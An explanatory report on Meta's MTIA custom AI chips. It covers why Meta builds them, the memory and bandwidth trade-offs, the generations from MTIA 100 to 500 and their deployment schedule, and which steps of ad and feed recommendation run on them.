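# Ranking, recommendation and generative AI workloads on Meta's MTIA chips

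## What is MTIA, and what kinds of AI work does Meta run?

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of chips that Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI assistant, develops with the chip designer Broadcom for its own data centres. Each chip is an application-specific integrated circuit, a processor designed for a narrow set of jobs, in this case running artificial-intelligence models and, more recently, training them. Meta does not sell the chips, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining MTIA*. It had hundreds of thousands of them in production by March 2026, according to its post *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). Most of the industry does this kind of work on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can carry out many calculations at once and come mainly from Nvidia.

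### Why Meta designs its own chips

Meta spends billions of dollars on GPUs and uses its own chips to supplement them. It cites cost, availability and fit with its workloads as the reasons.

A main goal of the second MTIA generation was to lower total cost of ownership, the usual measure of what hardware costs to buy and run over its whole life. In *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025) report an average saving of 44% compared with GPUs. According to *Expanding Meta's Custom Silicon to Power Our AI Workloads* (Meta, 2026), such savings arise because chipmakers usually design for the most demanding job on the market, the large-scale training of generative models, and customers then use the same chips for lighter jobs, often less cost-effectively. The 44% is Meta's own figure, and outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because nobody else can buy an MTIA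 chip.

GPUs became hard to get once the whole industry wanted them for generative AI. Coburn and colleagues say that in-house chips reduce the risk of "unpredictable GPU supplies." *Next Gen MTIA*, earlier conference slides by Maddury, Kansal and Wu (2024), lists capacity constraints from generative AI among the difficulties of deploying GPUs. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) describes Meta's effort to diversify its suppliers and depend less on outside chipmakers.

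The more technical reason is that custom chips can be designed to fit Meta's workloads. "Some of our workloads really are very customized to us," Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told an investor conference in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Li was speaking of ranking and recommendation, the models that choose and order the posts, videos and ads a person sees. Meta first used custom chips for this work, and as of March 2026 it had deployed them on a larger scale there than anywhere else.

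Coburn and colleagues deliberately did not design MTIA to run every model at Meta, because doing so could have made it worse at the models it suited. GPUs could run the others.

### Four kinds of work

Coburn and colleagues divide Meta's AI work into four categories, based on whether it is training or inference and whether it involves recommendation models or generative AI. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running the model on data and correcting its errors. Inference means using the finished model to answer a request or score an item. Generative AI models produce text, images or video.

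- **Recommendation training.** Meta takes records of what people watched, skipped or clicked and adjusts a model until it predicts such choices well. One example is GEM, a large advertising model that, as Rijo recounts, Meta trains on thousands of GPUs before transferring what it has learned into hundreds of smaller models that serve live traffic.
- **Recommendation inference.** Someone opens Instagram, and a trained model scores the candidates for the next place in the feed. In the example that Paul and Nellis gave for Reuters in May 2023, the choice is between a dance video and a cat meme.
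- **Generative training.** Meta builds a language model, such as those in its Llama family, from a large body of text.
- **Generative inference.** A person puts a question to Meta AI and the model writes a reply, or an advertiser asks for new wording and images for an ad.

For most of the time Meta has been designing chips, recommendation took up most of its AI computing. In 2019 it used over 79% of the processor cycles Facebook spent on AI inference, according to *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-Based Personalized Recommendation* (2019). In February 2023 Li said that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels", which Reuters (2023) contrasted with the rush into generative products elsewhere. Two years later, Coburn and colleagues reported that recommendation was still the majority of Meta's inference work. The measures differ slightly, and only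 Li's remark covers training as well as inference. Recommendation's large share explains why Meta designed the first two MTIA generations only for recommendation inference.

### What a recommendation model looks like inside

A recommendation model has to work with facts that are not quantities, such as which post a person is viewing. A post's ID is only a label, so the model can't meaningfully multiply it as it can a person's age. The standard solution is an embedding table, a large lookup table that holds a list of numbers for each ID. Training adjusts those numbers until they carry useful information about the item.

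The classic design, called a deep learning recommendation model, scores an item in three steps. The model looks up the rows for the IDs involved, such as posts the person has recently seen, and typically adds them together. It passes the ordinary quantities, such as age, through a small neural network. Another network then combines the two results to predict, for example, the chance of a click.

An embedding table with 100 million rows of 128 two-byte numbers would take up 25.6 gigabytes, and a model can have many tables. Coburn and colleagues report that typical ranking models at Meta are 100 to 300 gigabytes, about 90% of which is embeddings. Meta (2026) reported in an August engineering post on the MTIA 300 chip that embedding tables hold over 99% of the parameters in some models.

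By contrast, scoring one item can require little arithmetic, because the model reads only a few rows of each table. Among the conventional models that Coburn and colleagues list, the simplest needs about a million operations per item and the heaviest about two billion. A conventional language model uses nearly all of its parameters for every fragment of a word it writes, so one with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per fragment.

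Recommendation models and language models are becoming less distinct. Some newer recommendation models use parts of the Transformer, the design behind language models, to process a person's history as a sequence. One such ranking model at Meta takes up 2 terabytes and needs 80 billion operations per request, though a request can cover many items.

### Why a fast chip can sit idle

The most important properties of a chip for this work are its arithmetic rate, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The arithmetic rate is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Memory capacity limits how much of a model fits on the chip or beside it, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read or write each second. Bandwidth often determines how much of the arithmetic rate a chip can reach, although buyers tend to look at the arithmetic rate.

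Designers choose among three kinds of memory:

- **SRAM** sits on the chip itself. It is very fast, but it takes up silicon area, so there is little of it. The second-generation chip, MTIA 200, has 256 megabytes of shared SRAM, which delivers 2.7 terabytes a second.
- **LPDDR**, a low-power memory also common in phones, sits beside the chip. It is cheap and roomy but slow. MTIA 200 has up to 128 gigabytes of it, at 204.8 gigabytes a second, a thirteenth of the SRAM's speed.
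- **HBM**, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory dies placed close to the processor. It is both large and fast. It also costs more and draws more power, and Coburn and colleagues give those as the reasons for leaving it out of MTIA 200.

A short calculation shows what the gap in speed does. MTIA 200 can perform 177 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing that by each memory's bandwidth gives the number of operations the chip must find for every byte that arrives, if its arithmetic units are to stay busy:

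- from LPDDR: 177 trillion ÷ 204.8 billion ≈ 864 operations per byte
- from SRAM: 177 trillion ÷ 2.7 trillion ≈ 66 operations per byte

When a neural network layer's parameters are stored in LPDDR, the chip reads two bytes for each one. To score a single post, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations for every two bytes, or one per byte. The memory can therefore support only about 205 billion operations a second, roughly 0.1% of the chip's peak, and the arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time.

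The remedy is to score many posts in a batch, so that the chip uses each parameter for more calculations after loading it. The layer could in principle run at full speed with a batch of 864 posts if its parameters are in LPDDR, or 66 if they are in SRAM. This calculation leaves out the memory traffic for inputs and results, so the real thresholds are higher. Embedding lookups gain much less from batching, because adding a row to a total takes only one operation for every two bytes read, and different people's histories require different rows.

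Large batches have drawbacks, though. People are waiting for their feeds, so Meta cannot hold requests back for long to fill a batch, and a bigger batch also produces more intermediate results, which compete for space in the SRAM. Meta (2024), in *Our next-generation Meta Training and Inference Accelerator*, attributes MTIA 200's unusually large SRAM to the need to keep the chip well occupied even when batches are small. The remark by Maddury and colleagues that a GPU's peak performance does not always equal its effective performance can be read the same way, since a buyer gets little from arithmetic capacity that the memory cannot keep supplied with data.

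### From the 2022 setback to MTIA 200

Meta ran most of its AI work on CPUs rather than GPUs until 2022, according to a Reuters investigation based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people. Two of them said that Meta had also begun to use its own inference chip, and that by 2021 the combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs would have been. GPUs could also run a wider range of models. Meta cancelled a large-scale rollout of its chip planned for 2022. One source said it ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta had to redesign its data centres for the new hardware, with liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity. It declined to comment on its chip's performance or to say whether it had abandoned the chip.

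Reuters did not name the chip, but it was very probably the first MTIA. A few weeks later, in May 2023, *MTIA v1* (2023) introduced an inference chip that Meta had designed in 2020, and Paul and Nellis connected it with the earlier report. In *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, Joshi says outright that the two were the same chip, and that development started in 2020 with a full rollout due in 2022. Rijo treats the scrapped chip as an earlier one. The dates support Joshi's reading, as does the word "experimental", which Coburn and colleagues later applied to the first generation.

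Meta's engineers compared MTIA with a GPU on five recommendation models in 2023. They found that MTIA did more work per watt on models of low and medium complexity, but said they had not yet optimised it for complex ones.

Meta announced the successor on 10 April 2024, when the chip was already serving live traffic. Production models were running on it in 16 data-centre regions less than nine months after the first working silicon. Coburn and colleagues list the specifications of both generations. The values in the last two rows of the table below were calculated by dividing figures from their list.

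| | MTIA 100 (2023) | MTIA 200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC manufacturing process | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Arithmetic rate, 16-bit (trillion FLOPS) | 51.2 | 177 |
| Shared SRAM | 128 MB | 256 MB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 2.7 TB/s |
| LPDDR | 32–64 GB | 64–128 GB |
| LPDDR bandwidth | 176 GB/s | 204.8 GB/s |
| Design power | 35 W | 85 W |
| Operations needed per byte from SRAM | 64 | 66 |
| Operations needed per byte from LPDDR | 291 | 864 |

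(Meta's launch posts give slightly different power figures, 25 and 90 watts.)

Between the two generations, the arithmetic rate rose about 3.5 times and SRAM bandwidth nearly kept pace, but LPDDR bandwidth rose by only 16%. The extra arithmetic therefore helps models whose data mostly stays in SRAM, but does little for those that often access LPDDR. Meta noted in its 2023 post that memory bandwidth across the industry had been growing much more slowly than computing power for several generations of hardware.

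The table uses names from Meta's March 2026 post, which calls the first two chips MTIA 100 and MTIA 200. Meta originally presented them as MTIA v1 and "next-generation" MTIA, and its research papers call them MTIA 1 and MTIA 2i. The post also describes four successors, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, which all use HBM. Meta plans to use these chips to extend the family beyond recommendation inference.

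## Which MTIA chip is meant for which work?

Meta announced the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 on 11 March 2026, in a technical post on its AI blog and a shorter one on its news site. Only the MTIA 300 was already in use. Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to deploy all four by the end of 2027 and would keep buying chips from other companies. A week earlier, according to Bloomberg, Susan Li had said that Meta also planned processors for training future AI models.

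Meta changed the focus of its MTIA chips as its expected workloads changed. It first optimised the MTIA 300 for ranking and recommendation, its dominant workload before generative AI took off. As generative AI grew, Meta developed that design into the MTIA 400, which supports generative models better and can still run recommendation models. It then adapted the MTIA 400 into the 450 and the 500, both mainly for generative inference. "We see inference demand exploding at the moment," Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, said in an interview quoted in a news report on LexisNexis.

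The table gives each chip's main work, the other work it can take, and its progress in March 2026 and in later reports.

| Chip (code name) | Main work | Other work it can take | Status in March 2026 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | Recommendation inference | None | Experimental first generation, succeeded by MTIA 200 | No change announced |
| MTIA 200 | Recommendation inference | None announced | In live use for posts and ads | No change announced |
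| MTIA 300 | Recommendation training | None announced in March | In live use for training | Same; Meta described its networking in August |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | General; Meta plans to use it mainly for generative inference into 2027 | Recommendation training and inference, generative training | Lab tests finished, deployment in preparation | Manufacture planned from September 2026; start unconfirmed |
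| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative inference | Recommendation training and inference, generative training | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 | First samples under test in September; deployment planned for the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative inference | Recommendation training and inference, generative training | Mass deployment planned for 2027 | Design nearly complete in September; deployment planned for the end of 2027 |

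The first two MTIA chips did no training, although the family's name has always included the word "training". When the MTIA 100 appeared, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research newsletter, pointed out that it could be used only for inference. In its 2024 post on the MTIA 200, Meta still said its system would support training software "in the future". Meta has tested MTIA chips with large language models such as Llama, but it did not specify in March which generation it had used.

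### Two groups of chips for recommendation

Meta uses one group of MTIA chips to run recommendation models and another to train them, and some press reports confuse the two. The hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta mentioned in March run the models (inference) for both ads and "organic content", meaning posts and videos that nobody has paid to promote. The MTIA 300 trains the models.

The MTIA 300 helps train the models that choose content such as the next video in a feed, but older chips and GPUs run those models each time someone opens the app. The report that LexisNexis carries describes the MTIA 300 as "powering the company's ranking and recommendation systems", which readers could easily take to mean that it runs the models too.

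Meta did not break down its total by generation in either post. Most of the inference chips are presumably MTIA 200s, since Meta's engineers have described the first generation as experimental. Meta also gave no number for the MTIA 300, so the total does not show how much recommendation training has moved to Meta's own chips.

Inference and training also make different demands on hardware. An inference chip has to return its scores while a person waits. A training chip works through past records in the background, but has to exchange results constantly with other chips working on the same model. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026), in *MTIA 300*, identify this communication as the bottleneck in recommendation training and call the MTIA 300 the first chip in its family optimised for that training.

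The phrase "in production" can also be misunderstood. Software engineers use it for a system doing live work, which is what Meta meant when it described the MTIA 300 as in production for training. In chip manufacturing, it means that a factory is making the part. A July report that another MTIA chip would go "into production" in September used the manufacturing sense, so the chip could have met that date without running any models for Meta's users.

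### How a chip optimised for inference can handle everything

Meta said in March that the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 would be able to handle all its workloads, and that it had optimised the 450 and 500 "first" for generative inference. These statements are compatible because a chip can run every workload and still run one of them most economically.

Training and inference use many of the same basic operations for both recommendation and generative models. The chip multiplies large grids of numbers, reads parameters from memory and exchanges results with neighbouring chips. A programmable chip with enough memory can therefore run any of these jobs. The designers' main decision is how to divide the chip's cost and power among arithmetic, memory and networking, and the best division depends on the job.

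Meta changed that division from the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 450. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*, memory bandwidth doubled from 9.2 to 18.4 terabytes a second, while the arithmetic rate for 16-bit numbers rose only about 17%, from 3 to 3.5 quadrillion operations a second. Meta concentrated the improvement on memory bandwidth because it regards bandwidth as the most important factor in generative inference.

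The same division of arithmetic rate by memory bandwidth that gave 864 operations per byte for the MTIA 200's LPDDR gives these results for the newer chips and their HBM, again for 16-bit numbers:

- MTIA 300: about 98 operations per byte
- MTIA 400: about 326
- MTIA 450: about 190
- MTIA 500: about 181

A low figure suits work that reads a lot of data but does little computation on each byte, such as generating text with a language model or looking up embeddings in a recommendation model. The two inference chips are closer on this measure to the MTIA 300, which Meta built for recommendation, than the MTIA 400 is, so they may also run recommendation models well.

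An MTIA 450 could train a large generative model, but it is less suited to that work. Training usually processes big batches, so it depends more on arithmetic speed and less on memory bandwidth. Some of the money spent on the chip's bandwidth would therefore probably bring little benefit. In Meta's view, GPUs built for such training have the opposite problem when they run inference, because some of the money spent on their arithmetic speed brings little benefit.

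The MTIA 300's one advantage over its successors is a faster network between racks, at 200 gigabytes a second. Meta made it faster because the MTIA 300 links fewer chips within its local group and because recommendation models need the extra capacity. The MTIA 450 has almost six times the MTIA 300's 16-bit arithmetic rate and three times its memory bandwidth, but would not necessarily train a recommendation model that many times faster.

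Three of the chips are designed to handle all workloads, but Meta expects to use them mainly for generative inference "in the near future and into 2027". This includes the MTIA 400, even though the specifications list its focus as "general". Meta aims to use MTIA for generative training later, and wrote in March only that the new chips would lay the groundwork for it. Both posts give specifications and plans but no measured results for any of the four chips on a particular model, so the claim that three of them can handle all workloads rests for now on their design.

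The flexibility is still useful because Meta cannot be sure of its future demand. If fewer people use Meta AI than expected, Meta could move the chips to recommendation work, which it will have in any case.

### Why Meta wants a new chip every six months

Most of the industry releases a new AI chip every one to two years. Meta says it can now do so every six months or less. Its reason for the faster pace is that designers base a chip on a forecast of future workloads, but the chip often takes two years to reach production, and Meta's needs may be quite different by then.

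Frequent releases limit how far out of date the newest chip can become, although the two-year wait remains. Suppose every chip takes two years from forecast to deployment. If a company releases a chip every two years, the forecast behind its newest one is two years old on release day and four years old just before the next release. With a release every six months, that forecast is never more than two and a half years old.

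If each chip takes two years to develop and one is released every six months, a company also needs about four designs under way at any time. In September 2026, for example, Meta was due to begin manufacturing the MTIA 400, was testing the first samples of the MTIA 450, and was finishing the design of the MTIA 500.

Meta's workloads have been changing quickly. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li described a new advertising system called Meta Generative Recommender. Earlier systems scored every possible ad individually, while the new one uses language models to consider the content of ads and a person's preferences together, and then predicts the best ad. Engineers who planned a chip in 2024 around conventional scoring could easily have failed to anticipate this change.

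Demand for generative AI has also grown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the same call that daily users of the Meta AI assistant had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it and added its Muse Spark model.

A short cycle also gives Meta earlier access to new manufacturing processes, memory and packaging, but Meta must pay to design, test and install more generations of hardware. Meta argues that reusing parts keeps this cost down and that the savings from well-fitted chips can offset it. It has not published the figures needed to check these claims.

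### Reusing chiplets, racks and software

Some of the parts that Meta reuses are inside the chip. A traditional processor is a single piece of silicon, so changing one area can mean redoing the whole chip. Meta builds the newer MTIA chips from chiplets, small pieces of silicon with separate functions that a manufacturer joins in one package. Engineers can replace one chiplet and keep the others, which Meta says lets them make improvements in months rather than years.

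The MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The MTIA 400 combines two compute chiplets. The MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets in a two-by-two arrangement, two network chiplets, and another chiplet that connects the package to the server's main processor and to the wider network. The parts do not all need the same manufacturing process, so Meta can pay for the most advanced one only where it improves performance enough to justify the price. The compute chiplets contain spare processing elements, so Meta can use a chiplet even if a few of its elements are defective.

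The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share the same chassis, rack and network equipment in the data centre, so Meta can install a new generation in the space designed for the previous one. The MTIA 300 does not share this equipment. Krishnamurthy and Bland describe its racks as groups of 16 nodes, whereas an MTIA 400 rack joins 72 chips into one scale-up domain, a group of chips whose network is fast enough for them to work on one model together.

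When Meta turned to GPUs in 2022, it had to redesign its data centres, partly to bring in liquid cooling. The MTIA 400 can use a building's liquid-cooling supply, but Meta also offers it with air-assisted liquid cooling, in which racks beside the chips cool the liquid with air. Meta can therefore install it quickly in data centres that have no such supply.

The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 use the same rack, but each generation needs more power. The design power of each module rises from 1,200 watts for the MTIA 400 to 1,400 for the 450 and 1,700 for the 500. If every rack holds 72 modules, the modules alone would draw about 86 kilowatts per rack for the MTIA 400, 101 for the 450 and 122 for the 500. Meta can keep the floor layout and cables, but unless it planned for the increase from the start, it will have to add about 40% more power and cooling per rack to move from the MTIA 400 to the 500.

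A new chip every six months would be of little use if engineers had to rewrite their models for each one, so Meta keeps the same programming environment across all generations. It builds this environment on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework that originated at Meta. According to Meta, developers don't need to rewrite a model for MTIA, and the company can deploy the same production model on GPUs and MTIA chips at the same time.

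Adopting new hardware also takes effort when Meta did not design it. In an internal memo that Reuters saw in July 2026, Meta called adopting the latest GPUs at its scale "a heavy lift" and said it had lost time as a result.

### The schedule since March

Paul, Cherney and Nellis (2026) reported for Reuters on 9 July, in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, that according to the same memo, Meta planned to start manufacturing one of the new chips, code-named Iris, in September. Testing had taken only six weeks and found no major issues. Meta declined to comment.

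Iris is the MTIA 400, according to The Spokesman-Review's reprint of Bloomberg's story on the March announcement, which also gives the code names Arke for the 450 and Astrid for the 500. The timing fits too, since the MTIA 300 was already in use in March, while in September Meta had only just received its first samples of the MTIA 450 and had not finished designing the MTIA 500.

In March, Meta said it had finished testing the MTIA 400 in its labs. The six weeks of testing mentioned in the memo may be those same tests or a later round. Either way, the chip had passed its main technical checks by July, and the next step was to mass-produce it.

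There appears to be no public confirmation that manufacturing began in September as planned. On the July earnings call, Li described custom silicon in general terms, as a strategic investment that would give Meta flexibility and more leverage over its supply chain. Advanced chips usually spend months in fabrication and packaging, so even if manufacturing began on time, there would have been little time for large-scale use before 2027. As of December 2026, it is safest to describe the MTIA 400 as a tested chip with a planned production date and no confirmed use in Meta's data centres.

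The MTIA 450 is due to arrive in data centres in the first half of 2027, according to 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, a September 2026 report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) likewise describes the chip as under test in mid-September, with deployment to follow. In March, Meta had promised mass deployment in "early 2027". The newer wording allows for a start as late as June, but it does not necessarily mean a delay.

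The chip's manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), delivered the first 12 samples on 1 September. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they performed within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations. Engineers immediately used the samples to run models from Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

These are good signs for the schedule. A large gap between the simulations and the actual chip could have forced Meta to revise the design and order new samples, and running outside models so soon suggests the software was ready early. But the comparison is with Meta's own predictions, so it doesn't show how the MTIA 450 performs against a GPU. Song said that Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia currently ships, but 杨 gives no measurements to support the claim. Song also expected several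 more months of debugging and optimisation while TSMC increased its output.

The MTIA 200 took less than nine months to go from first working silicon to wide production use. At the same pace, the MTIA 450 would be in wide use by about the end of May 2027, within the period Meta has given. But the MTIA 450 is much more complex, with several chiplets and high-bandwidth memory in one package.

Some September coverage calls the MTIA 450 Meta's "third-generation" chip. It is the third of the four chips Meta announced in March, but the fifth in the family counting the MTIA 100 and 200.

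In mid-September, according to 杨, Meta expected to finish designing the MTIA 500 within about a month and to bring it into data centres at the end of 2027, on a larger scale than the MTIA 450. The gap between the two chips will be about six months, as Meta intends, if the MTIA 450 arrives near the end of its expected period, but closer to a year if it arrives in January. The six-month schedule is therefore still mostly a plan, and the MTIA 300 is the only one of the four chips that Meta has confirmed is in live use.

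杨 reports that Meta nonetheless plans to deploy more than one gigawatt of in-house chips over the 12 months from September 2026. At 1,400 watts each, one gigawatt of electrical capacity would supply at most about 710,000 MTIA 450 modules, and fewer in practice because servers, networks and cooling also need power. These deployments are a modest share of Meta's expansion. According to the memo described by Paul and colleagues, Meta planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and to double that number in 2027.

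Song expected deployment to accelerate after the first year unless the AI market or demand collapsed. Meta intends to focus on speed and throughput in the chips after the MTIA 500 and may use optical fibre to improve their performance.

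## Which steps in choosing posts and ads run on MTIA?

Meta has confirmed that MTIA chips can handle two steps in choosing ads. The first is retrieval, which searches all available ads for plausible candidates, and the second is the final ranking of the few that remain. Meta has also said that the chips help choose unpaid posts and videos, but not which steps they handle. Some of its newest models run on GPUs, and Meta has not published what share of feed, Reels or ad decisions are made using MTIA.

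### From a million candidates to a hundred

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has less than a second to choose from far more posts and ads than its best model could score in that time. It therefore uses a funnel, in which a simple model scores a huge number of candidates and keeps the most promising, and slower, more accurate models then score those. Coburn and colleagues give typical figures for three stages. The last column below is the number of candidates multiplied by the operations needed for each.

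| Stage | Candidates | Model size | Operations per candidate | Operations per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 50–100 GB | 1–10 million | 1–10 trillion |
| Early-stage ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 GB | 10–100 million | 0.1–1 trillion |
| Late-stage ranking | 100 | 100–300 GB | 200 million–2 billion | 0.02–0.2 trillion |

The late-stage model does about 200 times as much arithmetic per candidate as the retrieval model, but it scores one ten-thousandth as many candidates. Retrieval therefore accounts for about 89% of the total arithmetic, early-stage ranking for 9% and late-stage ranking for 2%, at both the low and the high end of the ranges. An MTIA 200 at its peak rate would need 6 to 63 milliseconds for the whole request.

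These shares depend heavily on how many candidates each stage passes to the next. Coburn and colleagues also write that retrieval can leave up to 100,000 candidates. In that case, early-stage ranking would need 1 to 10 trillion operations, as many as retrieval. Late-stage ranking would still need the fewest, even with a few hundred candidates.

The amount of arithmetic in a stage is also a poor predictor of how many chips it needs, because other things often limit its speed. In retrieval, preparing the data and sending it to the chip can take longer than the calculations. If each of a million ads had an embedding of 128 two-byte numbers, the server would have to send 256 megabytes, which would take 8 milliseconds over the MTIA 200's link of 32 gigabytes a second. Storing the embeddings in the memory beside the chip avoids this transfer but takes up space there.

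In early-stage ranking, the usual bottleneck is memory bandwidth, because the models do so little arithmetic on the data they load.

Meta keeps enlarging its late-stage ranking models because they determine what a person finally sees, but each increase makes it harder to respond in time. One ad-ranking model must answer 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds. A late-stage request also has only about a hundred candidates, so the chip can reuse each parameter less often than in retrieval, unless it combines several people's requests. Coburn and colleagues do not name a single bottleneck for this stage.

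### What a ranking model computes

A conventional ranking model has three main parts, and each makes different demands on a chip.

**Embedding lookups** take up most of the memory but need very little arithmetic.

**Dense layers** multiply their inputs by a grid of learned parameters. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million parameters and needs about 8 million operations per candidate. That layer alone would use most of the computation allotted to each candidate in even a heavy retrieval model.

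**Interaction layers** detect combinations of facts that affect the prediction. For example, a person interested in cooking is more likely to click on an ad for a frying pan, even though neither the interest nor the ad makes a click more likely on its own. One common method, the factorization machine, multiplies embeddings in pairs. 500 embeddings form about 125,000 pairs, which take about 32 million operations if each embedding has 128 numbers. Doubling the number of embeddings roughly quadruples the work.

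Two of Meta's newer designs, DHEN and Wukong, stack interaction layers so that later layers can combine the results of earlier ones. According to Coburn and colleagues, these models' predictions keep improving with more computing power, which is why late-stage models have grown to as many as 2 billion operations per candidate.

### Models that treat a person's history like text

Sequence models keep the order of the posts someone has seen, which a conventional model loses when it adds their embeddings together. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential sequence model from Meta called Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units (HSTU). Its input is a list of events, such as a person liking a pasta video and then skipping a football clip. HSTU processes these events much as a language model processes the words of a sentence.

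Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains how HSTU turns retrieval and ranking into the same kind of task. For retrieval, the model predicts which item should come next. For ranking, it predicts what the person will do with a given item, such as like or comment on it.

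These models appeal to Meta because they keep improving with more computing power. Zhai and colleagues found that quality rose predictably as they increased the computing power used for training about a thousandfold. Their models, with 1.5 trillion parameters, improved the metrics in live tests by 12.4%. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* that conventional models gain less from extra layers and features.

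The drawback is that attention, the operation that relates events in the history to one another, takes a lot of computation. If a model compares each event with all the earlier ones, a history of 16,000 events needs about 128 million comparisons in every layer, and doubling the length of the history quadruples that number.

Ding and colleagues describe a successor, ULTRA-HSTU, which applies 18 layers of attention to histories of 16,000 actions. They cut its cost in three ways:

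- The original HSTU listed each item and the person's response to it as separate entries. ULTRA-HSTU merges them, which halves the length of the list and cuts the comparisons to a quarter.
- It compares each event only with those in two windows of fixed size. If the windows held 500 events in total, a layer would need about 8 million comparisons instead of 128 million.
- After the first few layers, it can drop most of the history and apply the remaining layers only to the most useful part.

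Meta has deployed ULTRA-HSTU to billions of users, and Ding and colleagues report gains of 4% to 8% in consumption and engagement.

Coburn and colleagues write that models like HSTU increase complexity per request 10 to 100 times compared with the most demanding recommendation models. Their own figures only partly support this. They list 80 billion operations per request for HSTU ranking, but a conventional late-stage model that uses 2 billion operations on each of 100 candidates needs 200 billion. Comparing one HSTU request with scoring a single candidate gives a factor of 40, which does fit the claim.

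The figure for HSTU retrieval, 10 billion operations to search hundreds of millions of candidates, is also surprisingly low. Comparing one list of 128 numbers with 200 million other lists of the same length would alone take about 51 billion operations. The 10 billion probably covers only processing the person's history, with a separate index narrowing the search.

The 1-terabyte HSTU retrieval model would fill the memory of eight MTIA 200s, and the 2-terabyte ranking model would fill 16, even if each chip had the maximum of 128 gigabytes.

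Meta finished designing the MTIA 200 before it developed HSTU ranking models. Coburn and colleagues report that the chip can still run HSTU models of more than 10 billion operations per sample efficiently in small batches, but they do not say whether any of these models serve live traffic on MTIA.

The paper also gives contradictory limits for the chip on other models. In one passage, 2 billion operations per sample is unattainable because the memory is too slow, but in another the chip is expected to handle at least that many. The heaviest model with production results in the paper needs 1 billion, so that is the safest figure to treat as demonstrated.

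### Finding ads with Andromeda

Meta (2024) introduced Andromeda, its retrieval system for ads, in a December engineering post as a way to cut tens of millions of ads to a few thousand. Coburn and colleagues' example starts with a smaller pool of a million candidates.

Andromeda arranges ads in a hierarchical index so that it doesn't have to score every one. For example, if 10 million ads were in 10,000 groups of 1,000, the system could score the groups, choose the best ten, and then score the 10,000 ads inside them, making 20,000 predictions instead of 10 million. Meta trains the index and the prediction model together so that the groups suit the model's predictions. It says the system improved recall, the proportion of suitable ads that retrieval finds, by 6%, and improved ad quality by 8% for selected segments.

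Meta designed this version around Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU through a fast link. It stores the precomputed ad embeddings in the module's memory, which removes much of the data transfer that slows retrieval. The post's technical sections discuss only Nvidia's hardware, and its final section treats integration with MTIA as future work. The introduction mentions MTIA alongside Grace Hopper, though, so readers could easily conclude that Andromeda was already running on MTIA in 2024.

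The integration came about a year later. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li said the company had extended Andromeda that quarter so that it "can now run on Nvidia, AMD, and MTIA." The MTIA chip was presumably the MTIA 200, since Meta introduced the MTIA 300 for training. Some retrieval may have moved to MTIA earlier, since Coburn and colleagues mention that the MTIA 200's decompression hardware significantly benefits retrieval models.

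Li added that the extension, together with changes to the model, had nearly tripled Andromeda's computing efficiency. She did not separate the two effects, so the figure doesn't show how much MTIA contributed.

Meta has also continued to improve the Nvidia version. In April, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) described an AI system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. The system increased Andromeda's throughput on Nvidia GPUs by more than 60%. This suggests that Nvidia chips still handle a good deal of ad retrieval, although Meta has not said how it divides the work among the three suppliers.

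### Ranking ads, with help from GEM

The best-documented ranking model on MTIA, which Coburn and colleagues do not name, is one of Meta's five most important recommendation models and brings in a significant percentage of the company's advertising revenue. It grew from 140 million to 940 million operations per candidate during the eight months engineers spent adapting it to the MTIA 200, which puts it well within the range for late-stage ranking.

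The same paper gives results for nine production models on the chip. Four need between 480 million and 1 billion operations per candidate, so they are very likely late-stage models. The other five need between 15 million and 105 million and could be either early-stage or late-stage. Such light models would suit early-stage ranking, but Coburn and colleagues also say that Meta's late-stage models vary more than 60-fold, roughly the spread among all nine. Meta probably uses MTIA for early-stage ranking, but these figures don't prove it.

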